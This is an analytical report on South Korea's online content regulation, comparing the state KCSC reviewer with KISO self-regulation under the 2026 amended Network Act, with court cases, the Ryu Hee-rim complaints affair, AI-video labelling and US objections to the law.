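There is no sign that the Standards Commission issued its own ruling on the newspaper page, though some of the police requests may have reached it, since blocking usually starts with a corrective request. The commission has acted in other cases involving distorted history. On 18 June 2026 it decided to close or block four social media accounts, one of them on a Naver service, that had repeatedly disparaged the "comfort women", the victims of Japan's wartime military sexual slavery. Bae (2026), in *KCSC Blocks 4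 Social Media Accounts for Defaming 'Comfort Women'*, reported that the accounts had also distorted historical facts. The new law is meant to keep administrative agencies and the Standards Commission from ruling on whether a post is false and manipulated information, but the state still gets involved in disputes about history because the same post may also insult victims or break a criminal law.

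KISO ruled four months after the page first spread, by which time anyone who wanted to see it had probably done so. Most of the delay was not KISO's fault, because the law took effect only in July and a company then had to refer the post.

### What happens after a ruling

Each company chooses its own measure after a ruling, but KISO can recommend one. In the three cases that met the test, KISO asked for deletion and blocking. The companies' contract with KISO would make it awkward for them to leave such a post up with only a warning.

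The contract binds only the companies that signed it. If a copy of the newspaper page is on X or Facebook, KISO's ruling does not require those platforms to remove it. The amended Network Act requires them to handle reports, but they apply their own policies and may reach a different conclusion about the same picture.

### Labels on AI-made videos

Kakao labels AI-made short videos even when they break no rules. The videos appear in "Now", the third tab in KakaoTalk. Kakao shows only content suitable for all ages there and uses both staff and AI software to watch for harmful videos, according to 박.

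The AI Basic Act, which Kakao's labelling policy follows, mainly targets companies that provide generative AI products and services, rather than people who upload videos made with another company's tool. In practice, this leaves the platform to follow up on missing labels. Among the foreign platforms, TikTok requires a label on AI content that shows people or scenes realistically, and YouTube tells users to disclose when they use AI to make sexual or violent material.

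An AI label should make it harder to say that a video has a deceptive appearance under KISO's test, because viewers who see the label are less likely to take the video for fact. Removing the label could count against the person who does it, because the committee already treats the removal of source marks as a possible sign of intent to harm. But people who want to deceive have no reason to add a label, and a screenshot or cropped copy can lose one by accident.

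## The arguments over state review and self-regulation

People who argue about this system often have different content in mind. Supporters of a strong state reviewer usually point to sexual deepfakes, which almost everyone agrees should be removed but which are hard to get rid of, while people who distrust the reviewer usually point to posts about presidents, companies or history, where there is disagreement about whether to remove them.

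### Speed and foreign sites

The main argument for state review is that victims can't wait for a court to rule. The Seoul Administrative Court accepted a version of this argument in 2021, in a case about a post attacking a victim of sexual abuse on a film set. A criminal defamation complaint over the post had ended without charges, but the court still upheld the KCSC's request to delete it. The reasoning, as Yoon Sung-ock (2023) explains in *A Study of Internet Content Regulation in South Korea*, is that anonymous posts spread fast, so the KCSC may act early to prevent harm, without the strict proof a criminal trial requires.

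The argument for quick removal is strongest for sexual deepfakes, because a reviewer can usually see what the image shows and every new copy adds to the harm. It is weaker for defamation, because finding out whether a post is true or serves the public interest can take months.

Critics can reply that the state has not been reliably fast, as the backlogs of 2021 and 2025 showed, but those backlogs are mostly a reason to fill the commission's seats on time. KISO could not take over the work on foreign sites, because its decisions bind only its member companies, not the network operators that block sites. A block is easy to get round, but a victim whose image is on a foreign porn site may have no better option.

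The same power can block sites that many people think should stay up. In 2021, the KCSC had network operators block Women on Web, a Canadian organisation that gives advice on contraception and abortion. A lawsuit against the block failed, which the digital rights group Open Net Korea criticised, and a court upheld the block again in May 2024. In 2017, however, the Seoul Administrative Court ruled that blocking another entire site was unlawful. The KCSC had accused the site of breaching the National Security Act but had not checked whether it could block only the illegal pages.

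Open Net also objects to the filters that platforms must run against illegal sexual material. It filed a constitutional complaint against the "Anti-Nth Room Law", named after Telegram rooms where abusers sold videos of sexual exploitation. Open Net argues that such duties make companies monitor every post and leave users with only what the companies implicitly permit. The objection is weaker against the fingerprint filter, which checks only for known illegal videos, but the platform still has to scan everyone's uploads.

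### An appointed body decides what is illegal

Opponents of state review object that political appointees, rather than judges, decide whether a post is illegal. Yang and Kim (2011) studied the minutes of the KCSC's online review meetings from 2010. They noted that such review does not formally count as the censorship the constitution forbids, but may have the same effect if people hold back from posting.

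They also found that an average meeting dealt with 879 items, which would have allowed about 33 seconds for each even if the meeting had lasted eight hours. A decade later, around 93% of the items the KCSC reviewed still ended in a corrective request, according to Yoon Sung-ock.

That rate doesn't prove that the KCSC was careless, since most of what it reviews may be plainly illegal. It was much more cautious about complaints that a post infringed someone's rights, such as by defamation or a breach of privacy. It issued corrective requests for 19.8% of the 1,673 such items in 2020 and 15.1% of the 956 in 2021. The objection about haste therefore matters most for the few disputed posts in a long list of pornography and gambling sites, because a reviewer working quickly could easily miss them.

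A user whose post is removed can object within 15 days. But the objection goes back to the commission that made the decision, under the Korea Ministry of Government Legislation's *Enforcement Decree of the Act on the Establishment and Operation* of the KCC, which predates the 2025 reorganisation. After that, the user has to sue.

### What the courts have decided

Korean courts have consistently treated the commission as a state agency. They also treat a corrective request as a binding official act, because the platform must report what it did and may face an order if it refuses. This is why users can challenge a "request" in court. Yoon Sung-ock found seven such disputes, and the results were mixed:

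- **Cement:** A blogger wrote that cement made with industrial waste was harmful. The courts cancelled the KCSC's request because the posts relied on test results, concerned a public issue and were not clearly false.
- **A rude username:** The KCSC blocked an account whose name combined a swear word with a reference to Lee Myung-bak, then the president. The courts upheld the block, and the Supreme Court confirmed it in 2014.
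- **May 18:** The KCSC had posts removed that called the Gwangju uprising a revolt directed by North Korea. The Supreme Court let this decision stand in 2016.

The cement case also led the Constitutional Court to rule on corrective requests, and in February 2012 it upheld the provision that allows them. That May, the Seoul High Court cancelled the request about the blog, more than two years after the first judgment in the blogger's favour. The commission can therefore use a constitutional power unlawfully, and correcting the mistake can take years.

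Yoon Sung-ock, who sat on KISO's policy committee until 2021, thinks the courts were too easily satisfied. In the May 18 case, they treated distorted history as material harmful to young people. She points out that an age restriction could have dealt with that harm while leaving the posts available to adults.

Given the May 18 ruling, the Standards Commission could probably also have acted against the central claim of the AI-made newspaper page that KISO ruled on in September 2026. The Commission isn't meant to decide whether the page is false and manipulated information, but it could have used the older ground of distorting history.

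### What human rights bodies have recommended

Human rights bodies have been more critical than the courts. In 2010 the National Human Rights Commission of Korea recommended that a private self-regulatory body take over the KCSC's review of online content. Frank La Rue, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, visited the country that May. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (La Rue, 2011) criticised the growing number of prosecutions of people who disagreed with the government. According to UN News' *UN expert warns of increasing restrictions on free speech*, restrictions on online expression were among his main concerns, and he warned that prosecutions discourage speech even when the courts acquit. The National Human Rights Commission of Korea (2011) welcomed that his report reflected its own work.

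A few months later, the KCSC publicly censured one of its members, Professor K.S. Park. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, protested in *Censorship by Korea Communications Standards Commission* (2011) that Park had been promoting transparency and free expression.

These criticisms are about disputed speech and were made fifteen years ago, before the wave of sexual deepfakes, so they are little help in judging whether a private body could deal with foreign porn sites.

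### The complaints under Ryu Hee-rim

Ryu Hee-rim's tenure as chair of the KCSC, which began in September 2023, is the best test of whether someone can capture the reviewer. The dispute during that tenure concerned a March 2022 article by the online news outlet Newstapa, which suggested that Yoon Suk-yeol, who was president by the time Ryu took over, might have acted corruptly when he was a prosecutor.

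In November 2023 the KCSC fined four broadcasters, MBC, KBS, YTN and JTBC, a total of 120 million won for reporting on or quoting Newstapa's investigation. The next month, a whistleblower reported that Ryu had got relatives and acquaintances to file at least 50 complaints about the story. Such complaints had helped justify the urgent review that led to the fines.

If the whistleblower was right, the commission's chair was able to arrange the complaints it acted on. That undermines an important defence of state review, which is that a commission acting on complaints is responding to the public.

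The fines concerned broadcasting, so they don't directly show how the KCSC treated online posts. But it also acted against online criticism of the president in those months. In January 2024 it told network operators to block 37 YouTube videos showing Yoon arriving late for work, citing national security. In February it asked platforms to delete and block a video edited so that Yoon seemed to criticise himself in a speech. A viewer could have taken that video for satire, which the amended Network Act now exempts from its rules on false and manipulated information.

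Ryu also announced the emergency measures against sexual deepfakes in August 2024. With Ryu as chair, the commission was expanding its work for victims within months of acting against critics of the president. This makes the commission hard to judge as a whole and is a reason to separate its powers by type of content.

The 2025 reforms only partly address the risk of political interference. A National Assembly hearing should make it harder to appoint a partisan chair, but the commission can still review defamation and "harmful" content, and a politician who wants a video removed could complain on those grounds.

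### Whether KISO can refuse powerful people

Supporters of self-regulation argue that a private body can refuse officials' requests. In 2023, Seoul's mayor, Oh Se-hoon, asked for posts about his official residence to be deleted, saying they were false and defamatory. KISO refused. Asia Business Daily's *Seoul Mayor's Official Residence Defamation Post Deletion Refusal 'KISO'* reports that KISO's subcommittee found the posts drew on media reports and expressed personal opinions. Some of the wording was rude, but KISO considered that public figures have to tolerate such criticism of their official duties.

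KISO had also turned down religious organisations, former political officials and a private university that posters had called the worst in Korea.

The mayor's case is good evidence that KISO doesn't simply defer to rank. KISO had worked with the city since 2012 to remove advertisements for prostitution, and one of its staff had received a mayoral commendation in March 2022, according to its white paper. But Oh made his request as a person who felt defamed, and a mayor has no authority over Naver or Kakao. KISO would find it harder to refuse the KMCC, which supervises KISO's largest members.

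Supporters also point to KISO's first round of rulings under the new law, in which none of the 23 posts met the test. Kim Min-ho, who chairs the special committee, told Lee that Korean platforms were not deleting or blocking posts indiscriminately. His committee's rulings can't establish that, because companies refer only the posts they find difficult. A platform that deleted far too many posts would have no reason to refer them to KISO.

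### Platforms as judges of truth

Hwang Yong-seok, a member of KISO's special committee, criticized the new system, saying that the law provisionally makes platforms the judges of what is true. He thinks this concentrates power in the platforms, so someone must keep that power in check and the definition should apply as narrowly as possible.

The KMCC replies that the companies' decisions are not final, because a user can challenge them and eventually sue. That recourse protects a business that loses an important page more than someone who loses a blog post, since few people will go to court over a restaurant review. Hwang's objection also has little force for sexual deepfakes, because a moderator can take one down without deciding whether a claim is true.

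Kim Min-ho told Lee that the terms "intent", "purpose", "infringement" and "public interest" are all ambiguous, and asked for definitions anyone can understand.

The Constitutional Court has already found one of these terms, "public interest", too unclear for a law that restricts speech, and on 28 December 2010 it struck down the criminal offence of spreading false communications for that reason, according to CYRILLA's *Criminal Penalty on False Communication*. One of the two people who brought the case had posted that police had raped a woman during a protest. The other had posted that the country's foreign reserves had run out and that the government had told banks to stop buying dollars, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Criminal Penalty on False Communication* (2017).

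The new law uses the same term, but as one of several interests a post might infringe, and it mainly provides for damages and fines. The 2010 ruling therefore doesn't show that the new definition is unconstitutional, though it gives opponents a good starting point for arguing that it is.

Civic groups and people from online media filed a joint constitutional complaint in April 2026. The Mitsubishi Research Institute (2026) summarises their arguments in a review of foreign laws for a Japanese government panel. The complainants object to the higher damages, the fines and the extension of temporary measures, which platforms can now use against false and manipulated information as well as defamation. They say that blocking a post for up to 30 days because a user reported it amounts to prior censorship, and that officials could use such blocks to silence criticism.

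This resembles an older complaint by Open Net Korea that the law's takedown procedure forces companies to remove thousands of posts a day that they believe are lawful. Both are reasons to doubt how voluntary self-regulation is. KISO wrote its guideline to prepare for the amended Act, and its largest members would have had to handle reports of false information even if KISO had done nothing. But the companies still have a lot of freedom in deciding what to remove.

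### Korean and foreign platforms

In autumn 2026, critics complained that the system treats Korean companies unfairly. 변 reports that the critics expect Korean platforms to remove more posts after KISO's first findings of false and manipulated information, while foreign services such as Google's YouTube apply their own policies. A Korean portal could lose users if it deletes a post that remains available on YouTube.

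KISO's talks with two global companies could narrow this gap. But if every platform followed one standard, a writer whose post KISO wrongly judged false could no longer publish it on a platform that disagreed. JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* describes other critics' concern that differing standards could discourage political speech, presumably because people can't tell in advance what a platform will allow.

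The gap between Korean and foreign companies is more serious for sexual deepfakes, because a foreign site may not remove illegal material at all. Bringing Google into KISO would not help with an anonymous porn site that ignores removal requests.

### The proposal for an online safety law

The National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, thinks a private body can't keep judging posts one by one. 변 reports that the service wants a separate online safety law instead of repeated amendments to the Network Act. Critics worry that another set of rules would cause confusion.

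A single law could make the rules clearer, because illegal content, false information and filtering duties now fall under several laws and two commissions with almost the same name. But the present duties began only in July 2026, and KISO had made final rulings on just 34 posts by the end of September. A new law would also have to specify who decides whether a post is false, and the objections to giving that job to the state or to the platforms would still apply.

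### Objections from the United States

American politicians have also objected to the amended Act. On 6 August 2026 four Republican members of the US House Judiciary Committee (2026), including its chairman, Jim Jordan, told the KMCC's chair in a letter that the law could be used to censor Americans, and asked for a briefing by 20 August. Under Secretary Rogers of the US State Department had earlier warned South Korea against unnecessary barriers to digital services.

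Several of the letter's claims are wrong or overstated:

- It says the amendment does not define false information. The Act contains the three-part definition that KISO uses, although KISO's own chair finds the terms vague.
- It says the KMCC can fine people whom it deems to have spread false information. In fact, a court must have ruled on the information first. According to the Mitsubishi Research Institute, the fine also applies only to people who make a business of publishing facts or opinions online.
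- It says that most of the platforms covered are American. Three of the nine designated companies are American and five are Korean.

The letter is right that South Korea's ruling party took the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms, as a model, and that the KMCC gave companies no grace period. The commission considered a three-month period but decided against it, according to Financial News' *KMCC to Enforce 'False Information Law' Without Grace Period* (2026). Only DC Inside formally objected to being on the list.

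The letter's more general objection, that vague rules will make people afraid to speak, has plenty of support in South Korea. Journalists' associations fear that powerful people will use the law to deter critical reporting. The People Power Party, now in opposition, has prepared a bill to delete the disputed provisions. The International Press Institute, a global press freedom group, has called on the government to suspend the law and assess its effect on human rights.

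In the July briefing, KMCC official Shin had already set out the agency's main answer, that courts have the final word and the Act has a special rule against lawsuits brought to silence critics. This is a good answer to the fear that officials will decide what is true. It helps less when a platform mistakenly removes someone's post two weeks before an election, because a court is unlikely to restore it before the vote.
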